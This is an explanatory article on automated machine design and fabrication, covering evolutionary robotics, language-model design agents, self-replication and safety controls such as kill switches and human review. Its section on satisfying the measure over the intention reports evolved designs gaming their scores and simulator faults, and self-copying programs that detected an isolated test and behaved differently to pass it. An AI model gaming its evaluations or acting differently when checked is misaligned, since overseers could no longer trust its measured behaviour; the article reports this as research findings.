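# Machines that design and build other machines without human intervention: safety concerns and practical benefits

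## What counts as a machine that designs and builds machines

A machine that designs and builds other machines does work that people ordinarily do, both deciding what a new machine will be like and making it. Software already does much of the design work for some products, and printers, robot arms and assembly lines do much of the building. A few laboratory systems combine the two, turning a computer's design into hardware with little or no human labour. Interest in these systems comes largely from people who want equipment in places where workers cannot easily go, such as another planet or the inside of a nuclear plant. The worry is what could happen once such a system can also copy itself or alter its designs without anyone checking the result.

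*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a robot arm, called the mother robot, that designed and assembled small moving robots. A program chose how to combine ready-made cubes, and the arm glued them together. The apparatus then placed the finished robot in a test area and analysed how it moved, and those measurements informed the next design. The group's experiments covered 500 robots. *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots* describes a similar set-up that used a standard industrial arm with a gripper and a hot-glue valve. The cubes were six centimetres wide, and each held a battery, a small computer, a radio and a motor that turned one face. The mother robot did not make its cubes, however, and Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, list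 the 2015 work as "semi-automated".

### From a goal to a working machine

A design-and-build pipeline is the whole sequence of steps from a stated goal to a working machine: goal, design, simulation, fabrication, assembly, test and release. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *JARVIS*, that covers nearly all of these steps for electronic circuit boards, so it is a convenient example to follow.

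A person set the goal by asking in plain words for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency from a signal, in this case the 60 Hz hum of the electricity grid. An agent, a program in which a language model writes code and operates equipment, turned the request into a requirement that the board cut the hum by at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100 in voltage. The agent then chose a classic circuit of resistors and capacitors, calculated their values and drew the board. Before building anything, it simulated the job by running the real control programs in a digital twin, a computer model of the workbench. The simulation exposed five defects, including a test procedure that would have rejected a correct board.

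Fabrication makes the parts of a design, and assembly joins them. On the JARVIS bench, a desktop printer drew the conducting tracks in silver ink and laid down solder paste, a second machine placed the components, and a robot arm carried the board between stations. Test instruments then fed signals into the finished board and recorded the output. The board cut the hum by 50.6 decibels, and the run took 2 hours 39 minutes. The agent used the measurements to draw and simulate an improved version. The arm pushed the tested board out of its holder and onto the table, but the experiment did not include release, which is when a machine leaves the place where it was made and goes into use.

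Simulation cannot replace the physical test. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed small robots to cross obstacles, first using a simulator based on public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in that simulator, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts because tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears disengaged.

In an ordinary workplace, people are involved in almost every step of this chain. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual routine for a circuit board, in which an engineer reads the requirement, draws the circuit, lays out the board, carries it between machines, wires up the test equipment and interprets the readings. Robot makers work in a similar order, deciding on the body from experience and then producing software to control it (Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics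 workshop*). Automation is heaviest in the middle of the chain, where factory machines repeatedly make the same part from a design that people have already settled. Taking people out of the chain removes their chances to notice mistakes as well as their labour.

### Making a different machine each time

Factory automation normally makes the same product repeatedly. A system that designs its own products must instead build many unique robots without knowing their designs in advance. Hale, Buchanan and colleagues describe this as a major challenge in *The ARE Robot Fabricator*.

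Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, solves part of this. The printer builds an object up in layers from a digital file, so a new shape needs only a new file rather than a new mould. The Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) project, a collaboration of British and Dutch universities, used a printer that laid down plastic in layers 0.9 millimetres thick to make what the team called the robot's skeleton. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining steps. A robot arm pushes a "head", containing the computer and battery, into the skeleton while the plastic is still stuck to the printer. The arm then grips the head, pulls the skeleton free and sets it on a stand. Next it clips on wheels, sensors or joints, draws a cable out of each one and plugs it into the head. Finally, the robot receives its control program by radio.

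The head, wheels and sensors came from a store of finished units because, as Eiben and colleagues explained in 2021, no printer could produce a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. "Automated fabrication" means that machines make and assemble the parts of a design without human hands, but in practice some components are supplied ready-made.

### Genotype and phenotype

Many of these projects borrow their design method from biology, along with the terms phenotype and genotype. A robot's phenotype is the physical machine, and its genotype is the specification that encodes it, which Eiben and colleagues compare to DNA. To produce an offspring, software first writes a new genotype, either by randomly changing one parent's genotype (mutation) or by mixing the genotypes of two parents (recombination). This step is entirely digital and uses almost no resources. The second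 step is building the phenotype, which requires printers, robotic arms, materials and time. Robots that do well in a test are then more likely to become parents (selection), and the cycle repeats.

A genotype can encode a robot without resembling an engineering drawing. In the mother robot experiments, it recorded the building sequence. According to Angus and colleagues, this is one reason 96 per cent of the 500 robots were feasible to build. In the ARE project, software decoded the genotype by determining whether to put plastic at each point in the printer's build space. A repair program then removed loose fragments and overhangs that the printer could not make, so the finished robot could differ from the one its genotype encoded.

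Writing a new genotype and building a machine from it are separate steps. Eiben and colleagues observe that people could therefore examine the genotype before construction and destroy it if it fails a safety test.

### Five questions for any system

Descriptions such as "self-building" or "autonomous" cover very different machines. Five yes-or-no questions separate them.

1. Is design automated? It is if software, and not a person, settles the shape, parts or controller of the machine.
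2. Is fabrication automated? It is if machines make and assemble the parts without human hands, allowing for components that come from outside.
3. Does the system reproduce itself? Self-reproduction requires a machine or factory to make another working one of its own kind. A car factory does not do this, and neither did the mother robot, whose products were small moving robots and not robot arms.
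4. Do the offspring vary? In exact copying they do not differ from the parent. Where they do differ, and the differences pass on to later generations, there is inherited variation. The parent need not do the building: in the 2015 experiments one robot's design gave rise to the next, while the arm built both.
5. Does a person review the machine before release? Human review means a check with the power to refuse. Watching is not enough.

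A system can automate one part of designing and building machines without automating the rest. RoboBuilder automates design but not fabrication. People assembled all 135 of its robots by hand, in an estimated 240 hours. A Lego robot by Suthakorn and colleagues, which *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes, does almost the reverse. People designed it, and it follows lines on the floor, finds four ready-assembled sections and joins them into a working copy of itself that carries the same program. It designs nothing, and its copies do not vary.

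JARVIS automates both design and fabrication, but it makes circuit boards, not copies of its own bench. It is the least clear case on human review. A person read the plan and approved it in one typed sentence before the build, and another safety rule keeps someone beside the arm's emergency stop. Nobody inspected the board during the run, and software judges the finished product against criteria that the agent wrote. Zhou and colleagues regard the approval as a safety step for this first stage and expect that, in a mature system, the stated need alone will start the work. The operators could therefore drop the human review without changing the machines.

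The usefulness of a self-reproducing system depends on what it makes besides copies of itself. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, use the term "maker-replicators" for systems that produce other goods as well as copies. A machine that only copied itself would be of scientific interest but would not do practical work such as building roads.

### Second-order engineering

In first-order engineering, people construct a robot for some application. Eiben and colleagues call automated design second-order engineering, in which people construct an evolutionary system that then constructs the robot. People still choose how genotypes encode bodies, how mutation and recombination work, which materials are available and what test is used to select parents, but they do not choose the resulting robot.

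The ARE project is a small example of how indirect this influence can be. The team wanted a rich variety of bodies. They required every skeleton to include a ring around the head so that there would always be somewhere to attach wheels and sensors, and the printer left little room for other structures at floor level. Angus and colleagues report that the rule and the printer's limits together filled the population with flat, ring-shaped robots that differed very little.

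Eiben and colleagues conclude that ethical and safety requirements must become rules for the people who set up the evolutionary system, because those people have less control over what it produces. They argue that evolution adds risks of multiplication, maladaptation and domination to all the familiar problems of robot ethics. The concept was developed for evolution, which relies on random change and large numbers of failures, and it fits a system like JARVIS less closely. Such a system also places software between the engineer and the product, but the software produces one design and a written plan that a person can read in full, whereas an evolutionary run may produce hundreds of designs without reasons for any of them.

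### Where production happens, and whether copies differ

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) classify machines that build machines by whether production is central or distributed and whether the copies are identical or altered. They were working on a self-reproducing machine for the Moon and wanted to know how to keep it from multiplying out of control.

| | Central production | Distributed production |
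|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Conventional factory | Self-replicators without evolutionary variation |
| Altered copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators with evolutionary variation |

A conventional factory makes its products as alike as it can and checks their quality before distributing them. Its products cannot make more products, so output grows only if somebody expands the factory.

EvoSphere is Eiben's concept for evolving robots under supervision. It has a birth clinic that builds the robots, a nursery where they learn to control their bodies, and an arena where only those that perform the desired function become parents. Genotypes may recombine freely, but only one centre can turn them into hardware. That centre has a kill switch that lets people halt reproduction, and with it evolution. Existing robots would keep working after someone used the switch.

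With distributed production, each machine can make others. If the copies are identical, people have to deal with a growing number of machines, but of a kind they already know. Ellery and Eiben want this type for the Moon, and they propose error-correcting codes to keep the instructions from changing as they are copied. The Lego robot is also of this type, though it works on a very small scale and has its parts laid out for it. In the remaining type, distributed production with altered copies, the machines grow in number and also change in form and function, and there is no central workshop where people could stop the growth or the changes.

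Ellery and Eiben use "self-replication" for both exact and altered copying, while other writers reserve "self-reproduction" for copying that permits variation, so the term alone does not show which row of the table an author means. The table also does not show who designed the first machine or whether a person checks the later ones. Central production makes such a check feasible but does not guarantee that anyone does it.

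### A short history

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts that its robots do most of the work in the factory that produces them, but production cannot continue without a secret formula locked in a safe. The climax is a struggle for that formula, and so for control of the robots' reproduction. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes an earlier example. In 1833 the inventor John Adolphus Etzler planned a society without work, built around machines that would cast more of themselves from moulds, and he based his finances on a tenfold increase every year. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann formalised the idea as a machine that builds from a stored description and also copies the description. Researchers built simple physical models of self-reproduction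 in the 1950s. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robots in simulation and printed their bodies, though *Toward Growing Robots* notes that people had to assemble them and add the motors. In 2005 a robot made of Molecubes, motorised cubes that attach to one another, built an identical copy of itself from further cubes, with no genotype to mutate. The mother robot followed in 2015. In 2016 the Robot Baby Project added offspring with genotypes to the same environment as their parents, and in 2019 the ARE project demonstrated hands-free construction from a genotype. In 2023 Angus and colleagues presented the ARE system as a set of lessons rather than a success for others to replicate.

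## How software designs a machine without a human designer

The systems described so far design machines in two ways. The mother robot and the ARE project used evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of designs and keep the ones that do well in a test. JARVIS and RoboBuilder use language models, which propose a design outright and revise it when a simulation or a measurement exposes a fault. With both methods, the final design depends largely on the test that people choose.

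### An evolutionary algorithm, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm mutates, recombines and selects designs in a cycle that depends on a score called fitness. A program scores each design after a test, usually in simulation. *Evolutionary Field Robotics*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a version in which fit designs stay in the population and their children replace the less fit.

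Suppose a walking robot's genotype is just two numbers, the length of its legs and the number of steps it takes each second. A crude simulator moves the robot forward one leg length per step for ten seconds. Any robot with legs longer than 12 centimetres falls over at once and scores zero. After each round of tests, the program keeps the best two of the four robots in the population and replaces the others with two children.

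| Robot | Origin | Leg length (cm) | Steps per second | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting population | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| B | Starting population | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| C | Starting population | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| D | Starting population | 13 | 1 | 0 (falls) |
| E | Generation 1: legs of B, step rate of A | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| F | Generation 1: A with longer legs | 7 | 2 | 140 |
| G | Generation 2: E with longer legs | 13 | 2 | 0 (falls) |
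| H | Generation 2: E with quicker steps | 10 | 2.5 | 250 |

A and B survive the first test and produce E and F, which raises the average score of the population from 75 to 140. E and F survive the second test and produce G and H. G fails because mutation is random and this time made the legs so long that the robot topples. H is the best so far. The program selects pairs of numbers only by their scores, without analyzing why long legs and quick steps work well together.

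The best legs in this example would be exactly 12 centimetres long, and no robot has them yet. The search might find them in the next generation or never. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes this lack of a guarantee as a drawback of the method.

Real robots also need a controller that suits the body, and random recombination can give a child a joint that its inherited controller cannot move. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, argues that each new robot therefore needs a period of infancy, during which the body stays fixed while a separate search improves the controller. The robot's score counts towards selection only after this period.

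### The GOLEM project

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved body and controller together, without such a learning stage. Their software, GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics), designed robots from straight bars connected by ball joints, with linear motors that could lengthen or shorten some of the bars. A small network of artificial neurons controlled how far each motor moved. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to anything.

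The search started from 200 empty machines with no bars or neurons. Fitness was the distance that a machine's centre of mass travelled during 12 cycles of its control network. The search produced new machines by mutation alone, without recombination. Each new machine had a 10 per cent chance of a small change to the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection, and a 3 per cent chance of gaining or losing a link between a neuron and a bar. Rarer mutations added or removed loose parts.

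Typically, no machine moved for the first several tens of generations, because a machine cannot move until a network with a varying output happens to be connected to a motor. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and needed about 100,000 simulated tests. The final machines usually had around 20 building blocks. Some were symmetrical, although nothing in the code required it. Lipson and Pollack suggest that a symmetrical machine is more likely to travel in a straight line and so covers more ground.

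Lipson and Pollack selected three winning designs to build. A program converted each design from points and lines into a solid model, using ready-made shapes for a bar, a joint and a motor mount. A commercial 3D printer then made the body in a single piece, with each ball already inside its socket. Thin plastic supports held the moving parts in place and broke off at the first movement. Printing took 12 to 22 hours. By their account, people intervened only to snap in standard motors and to enter the printer's capabilities into the simulator beforehand. A purchased microcontroller ran the evolved network.

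| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Real distance, adjusted for scale (cm) | Real distance as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | nearly 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

All three machines moved in the way the simulation had predicted, by ratcheting, pushing or dragging themselves along. Two covered far less ground than predicted because their limbs slipped, and Lipson and Pollack concluded that the simulation's model of friction was unrealistic.

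### The gap between simulation and reality

Roboticists call this difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap. In simulation the pusher travelled more than twice as far as the tetrahedron, but on a real floor the tetrahedron travelled much farther. This reversal is a worse problem than the lost distance, because selection depends on ranking designs correctly. A search can also widen the gap. If a simulator exaggerates grip, designs that rely on grip get inflated scores and therefore more offspring. Three robots are too few to show that this happened in GOLEM, but the results are consistent with it.

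Simulation remains attractive because building robots is slow. Eiben estimates that a robot takes 12 hours to manufacture and about a minute to test, so one workshop would need about 501 days to build and test 1,000 robots. Testing 1,000 new controllers in an existing robot would take less than a day. Building a robot for each of the 100,000 tests in a single GOLEM run would take about 137 years at Eiben's estimated rate. Experiments that build each generation therefore use far fewer robots.

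Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Lipson and Pollack added random noise and restricted their robots to slow movements in which the body is stable at every instant. Such movements are easier to simulate, but the restriction ruled out jumping. Other groups build an occasional robot during the search to check its score. Eiben describes a closer mixture, in which simulated and physical robots share one genetic code and can be parents of the same child, and the physical trials help correct the simulator. He also recommends rejecting genotypes before construction if the workshop cannot build them or if they lack something essential, such as a battery.

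Testing on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the resulting design may work only on the hardware and in the conditions used for testing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. After 5,000 generations, the circuit could perfectly distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on that chip's manufacturing quirks. When Thompson disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, performance dropped, apparently because those components had been influencing it electromagnetically.

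### Language models as designers

A language model has been trained on a great deal of engineering text and code, so it does not have to start a design from scratch, but that knowledge is not enough by itself. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to design soft arms and grippers that bend when motors pull on cables, known as tendons. As a baseline, they gave the model a task and asked for a complete simulation file in one go. Almost none of the files worked. Some contained invalid code, and others described bodies that collapsed or flew apart.

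AID-SR divides the design work among several agents and sends faults back for correction up to eight times. One agent suggests concepts and another writes the simulation file. A program then runs the motors in the simulator and applies fixed rules to diagnose faults, such as parts that collide or motors that have no effect. Other agents place the robot in its surroundings and judge whether the design makes sense for the task.

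Across 14 tasks, 96.2 per cent of the designs were valid, meaning they ran without failing and looked plausible to a person who inspected them. Only 26.7 per cent could do their task after training. The success rate was 79 per cent for pressing a button, 7 per cent for opening drawers and zero for brushing a wall with controlled force. When the team removed the simulator check, the share of valid designs fell to zero, so the high validity rate depended as much on the simulator's feedback as on the model. The team also printed and assembled three of the best designs and had them catch or grip real objects.

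Newer models make fewer mechanical mistakes. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the same picture of a gorilla, the tasks the robot should perform, specifications for the motors and examples of how such motors fit into an assembly. Before building anything, they ran 23 checks on each design, such as whether screws had room for a screwdriver, whether load-bearing parts were thick enough and whether limbs could move without hitting each other. GPT-6 Astra passed 15 checks, GPT-5.6 Terra six, GPT-5.6 Sol five and GPT-5.5 four. In the designs from the three older models, solid parts passed through one another. The comparison uses only one design from each model, so it shows a large difference but doesn't measure it precisely.

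Software largely designed the gorilla, but the best model's design still failed eight checks, and the team had to correct the faults by hand before the robot could be built. The team then printed the parts and assembled them with eight purchased motors, so fabrication was only partly automated. The robot walked and waved using controllers that an agent had trained in simulation.

An ordinary evolutionary search keeps the best designs but not the reasons why thousands of others failed. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Robotist, a system that uses GPT-5.5 to record such lessons. It designs flat simulated robots made of square cells, each of which is empty, rigid, soft or one of two types of actuator. After each round of tests, the language model records structures that helped or failed, with the evidence for each. One entry might be to use a rigid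 frame around the actuators, and another to avoid a brittle connection at the base. The model uses these entries to propose the next designs, while random mutation continues alongside it.

The baseline was a standard genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, given the same number of tests. On a five-by-five grid, Auto-Robotist averaged higher final scores on all seven tasks, but the gains were uneven. It scored 8.19 against 6.40 in carrying a load and 9.55 against 9.54 in walking.

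The stronger evidence comes from applying the lessons to a ten-by-ten grid, where 100 cells with five options each allow more than 10<sup>69</sup> arrangements. Given the earlier library and an example of a successful small robot, the system scored 7.22 at carrying, compared with 1.38 for the genetic algorithm. Enlarging the best small carrier scored only 0.16, so the written rules contained useful information that the shape alone did not. Wang and colleagues built no hardware, and they warn against treating lessons from a simulator as designs ready for manufacture.

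Language models also design chips. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report that their company's agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours without human help. They compare the processor's speed to that of an Intel laptop chip from 2011. Although the paper's title says "built", the agent produced a file ready to send to a chip factory, not a physical chip, and the clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz was calculated from the layout.

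*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes a project that got closer to physical hardware but gave its agents less autonomy. Engineers guided the agents, especially during debugging, and the team loaded one of the resulting processors onto a reconfigurable chip of the same general type that Thompson used.

### Satisfying the measure and missing the intention

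If the toy example had no rule about falling over, Robot D, with its 13-centimetre legs, would score 130 and win the first test, and over later generations the legs would grow without limit. The program would be working correctly, because it has access only to the score. The mistake would belong to the person who wrote the score and forgot to require that a walking robot stay upright.

Karl Sims had a similar surprise in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, who collected first-hand accounts of such surprises, Sims rewarded average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. The search instead produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, some somersaulting to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the program began measuring.

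Peter Krcah later tried to breed jumping creatures by rewarding the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were motionless towers. He then changed the measure to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures' scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched them, he found that they were not jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they fell head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air. Both measures seemed reasonable before anyone optimised for them, and he could not have detected the problem from the scores alone.

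Other designs worked only because of faults in the simulator. In Sims's swimming experiments, small errors in calculating fast movement added up, so creatures could swim fast by twitching tiny body parts, using energy that had no physical source. Nick Cheney's group evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved time by calculating less often for bodies with few cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which sank slightly into the ground between calculations. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes moved them along. Real ground would not have done this, so a robot built to that design would not have moved.

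Sometimes a requirement is so obvious to experts that nobody writes it down. An evolved lens system met every formal specification and outperformed two published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Adding a check does not necessarily solve the problem, because designs can adapt to the check too. Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying computer programs from copying themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed and spread. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying had a chance of passing, and these spread instead. He succeeded by tracking copying rates down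 each line of descent and removing any programs that copied faster while they were running.

These stories show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as highlights. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. In most cases the researchers eventually noticed the fault, usually by watching the result instead of relying on its score, and corrected it.

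The evidence so far suggests that a language model still needs an accurate test of its designs, even though it has been trained on text about gravity and lenses. Some of the designs in Chen and colleagues' study performed well in simulation even though their tendons passed straight through other parts of the body. Others had motors with far more power for their size than almost any real motor. The simulator allowed both, and the feedback gave the model no reason to change them. RoboBuilder's agents had a similar difficulty with tyres and joints.

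### Designs that people would not have considered

A search that is free to exploit loopholes can also find good designs that engineers would have dismissed. Eiben gives the example of a robot to monitor a remote rainforest. Nobody knows whether it should have legs, wheels or both, or whether it should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush the plants. An engineer has to settle on one idea early, while an evolutionary search can keep exploring many.

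To help a six-legged robot cope with damage, Antoine Cully's team evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation, sorted by how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the category in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but the search found a gait for it in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. A damaged robot could use the collection to find a working gait in less than two minutes of trials.

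Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Many of them reached it by spinning in loops instead of steering towards it as the textbook design does. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook method failed, and was less affected by small differences between robots. Because the robots were physical, their success did not depend on a flaw in a simulator.

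However, the software does not usually produce unusual designs. *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots*, a review that includes GOLEM, notes that evolved designs are often recognisable from the history of biology or engineering. Eiben wrote in 2021 that most evolved robots could do so little that a physical version would be practically useless. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still described most of their generated robots as relatively simple, although one of the three they built was an unusual gripper with six fingers that curl into a helix around small objects.

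The method has done best where people could put most of what they wanted into the score. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He wrote separate measures for having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light enough to carry, and the search produced several kinds of table from random starting points. Somebody built one, and it had been in use for nearly twenty years when Lehman and colleagues published their collection.

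## How the designs are built, in laboratories and in factories

Most evolved robots exist only in a computer. Eiben noted in 2021 that the huge majority of publications on robot evolution describe digital work, and even the GOLEM team built only three machines, after its searches had ended. The mother robot, the Robot Baby Project and the Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) project later connected the search more closely to physical construction. All three made small robots in a laboratory. In September 2026 the Chinese companies UBTECH and XPeng started production lines on which machines do much of the work of building full-size humanoid robots, although people designed the robots.

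### The mother robot

In the mother robot experiments, a genotype was a list of one to five genes, one for each block in the finished robot. Each gene specified how to turn the unfinished robot, which new block to pick up and how to turn it, and where to glue it on top. It also set how far a motor swung and at what point in the cycle. The arm could use motorised cubes or plain wooden blocks half as wide.

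The arm carried out these steps without checking whether each had worked, so the workbench was set up to correct small errors. The blocks sat at fixed positions in a grid. A cardboard frame with a springy lip pushed each motorised cube back to the centre after the arm had turned it, and masking tape, sticky side up on foam, held the unfinished robot in place. The arm then moved the robot to a test area, where an overhead camera recorded how far it travelled in eight seconds, or four in the later runs. A robot's score was its average speed, and a failed build scored zero.

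Brodbeck and colleagues ran the process five times, with ten generations of ten robots in each run. The fastest designs in a generation went into the next one unchanged, so the total of 500 robots includes some designs more than once.

| Run | Floor | Best three robots, first generation (cm/s) | Best three robots, last generation (cm/s) | Increase | Variety of bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | 1.6 | 2.9 | 81% | 6.1 |
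| 2 | Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 123% | 5.2 |
| 3 | Carpet | 3.1 | 6.2 | 100% | 7.7 |
| 4 | Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 139% | 4.0 |
| 5, with human help | Soft foam | 5.0 | 7.2 | 44% | 10.5 |

The last column gives the effective number of body types. The group sorted the robots into types by size and compactness and calculated N = e<sup>H</sup>, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is the share of robots in each type. N is 5 if the robots are divided equally among five types, and close to 1 if nearly all of them belong to one type.

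Speed rose in every run, so the overall trend is unlikely to be luck. The individual percentages are less reliable because the group ran each set-up only once, and the same design could score differently when retested. The fifth run had the smallest percentage improvement, but it began with designs that had done well in earlier runs.

In the first four runs, one type of body took over the population, largely because of the arm that built the robots. Its gripper could not hold more than 550 grams, so a robot could have at most three motorised cubes. The robot also had to fit within 30 centimetres in each direction and balance by itself at every stage of construction, and the arm could add a block only to the highest one. Software rejected most genotypes that broke these rules. About 19 per cent of mutations to one-block designs failed the check, compared with 55 per cent for three-block designs,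 so larger robots were harder to improve.

For the fifth run, the group dropped the balance rule, and a person steadied any robot that might fall over during assembly. Variety rose, and successful new bodies were still appearing in the last generation. The group had also made mutations more likely to add or remove a block, so the person's help was not the only possible cause. A separate calculation, using 1.25 million random genotypes, isolates the effect of the building rules. Variety was 8.9 with all the rules in force, 23.2 without the balance rule and 35.6 with no rules at all.

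Iida writes in *How we built a robot that can evolve* that the mother robot could manufacture its children "without human intervention". That was true only of the assembly and testing in the first four runs. After each test, people took the robot apart and cleaned the glue off its blocks. In the fifth run, they also inspected every robot before its test and switched off motors that might hit another part.

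The mother robot took about ten minutes to design, build and test each child, according to I-Connect007's *On the Origin of (Robot) Species*. A run of 100 robots would therefore take about 17 hours, not counting repeated builds and tests. Eiben estimated 12 hours to manufacture a single robot. The mother robot was much faster because it glued together finished cubes and printed nothing during a run, but this also kept the children so simple that, as Iida acknowledges, they could not become mothers themselves.

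### The Robot Baby Project

The mother robot tested its products one at a time, and a program on a desktop computer decided which would become parents. *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which the robots operate at the same time in one physical habitat and no central program selects the parents.

The experiment began with two robots and produced one child. It connected the stages of a robot's life, from the parents' activity to the birth of a new robot, but a single birth cannot show whether later generations would improve. The parents supplied the child's genotype but did not build its body. People still had to do some of the construction, and Eiben and colleagues note that the robots had no sensors.

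### The ARE project and its robot fabricator

The ARE team designed the Robot Fabricator, which combines printers, a robot arm and a store of parts, to build robots with sensors and more varied bodies without human hands. Hale and colleagues presented a proof of concept in 2019. Hale, Angus and colleagues extended it to robots with joints in *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution* (2020).

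The printers could make only the plastic skeleton, so the team kept five kinds of ready-made unit in the store: the head, a wheel, a powered joint, a castor (a ball that rolls freely) and a sensor that measures distance and detects infrared light. A search could choose how many wheels a robot had and where they went, but it could not design a better motor. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected printers to be able to make motors, sensors, batteries and processors in the near future.

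The join between a unit and the skeleton had to suit both the printer and the arm. The team put the complicated half of each spring clip in the ready-made unit and printed the simple half as part of the skeleton. They chose ordinary headphone plugs for the cables because the plugs fit at any rotation and have a tapered tip, which helps when the arm is slightly off target.

These choices gave the search less freedom than a 3D printer seems to offer. The printer's plate was 28 centimetres across, but the base for the head took up 13 centimetres in the middle, leaving about 7.5 centimetres on each side. The space above the head and above every clip had to stay empty so that the arm could reach in. Shallow overhangs needed temporary supports that a person would have had to remove, so the software had to avoid such overhangs or fill in the space below them. Every robot also had a flat underside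 because printing starts on a flat plate. Angus and colleagues consider this a serious loss, since the shape of the underside affects how a robot crosses rough ground.

Electrical power restricted the designs further. A cable's resistance lowers the voltage at its far end, and if the voltage drops too far, the small processor in a joint resets and the joint fails. Each cable had a resistance of about one ohm, and a leg could lose no more than two volts. In a leg with two joints, the current for the outer joint passes through both cables. If the inner joint draws I₁ amps and the outer joint I₂ amps, the voltage lost by the end of the leg is:

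(I₁ + I₂) + I₂ = I₁ + 2I₂

A leg is therefore reliable only if I₁ + 2I₂ is no more than 2, where I₁ and I₂ are the currents in amps drawn by the inner and outer joints. An inner joint drawing its full 1.25 amps leaves 0.37 amps for the outer one. If the outer joint needs 0.75 amps, the inner one can draw only 0.5. Because of this and other limits in the power supply, a robot could have at most four legs strong enough to walk on, with two joints each.

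The team's hope that its robots would eventually run unattended, and perhaps recharge themselves, made the power shortage worse. Lithium batteries would have made this goal harder to reach because they have more complicated charging and safety requirements, so the team chose a weaker type. Angus and colleagues cite the decision as an example of an ambitious goal getting in the way of a realistic one.

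The software also had to handle designs that the fabricator could not build. Discarding them removed a large share of the population and ended many lines of descent. Repairing them preserved more lines, but then a small change to a genotype could change the robot greatly or not at all. That made good designs hard to refine, because refinement depends on small changes having small effects.

Angus and colleagues give only qualitative results, with no measured increase in speed to compare with the mother robot's. One robot had two wheels on one side and four castors on the other, and drove in a straight line because the castors caught in the gaps between the floor tiles. Another had a wedge of plastic that pushed it around the corners of obstacles without sensing them. The team had hoped for solutions like the wedge, but such useful skeletons were rare.

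The fabricator needed no human labour once a design was ready, but people still supplied the finished units. The search took place in simulation. The project ultimately aimed to combine this search with evolution among the physical robots, but the 2023 account reports no such result.

The latest entries on the project's news page at the University of York date from 2021, but members of the team have continued the research. In *An Investigation of the Factors Influencing Evolutionary Dynamics in the Joint Evolution*, Le Goff, Buchanan and Hart (2024) study robot bodies that a workshop could make, with printed frames, wheels, legs and sensors. They examine whether a search should replace a whole generation at once or one robot at a time, how children should replace parents, and whether to reward performance or novelty. The paper does not describe a new fabricator.

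### UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a new factory in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The plant covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). It makes two families of industrial robot, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr.

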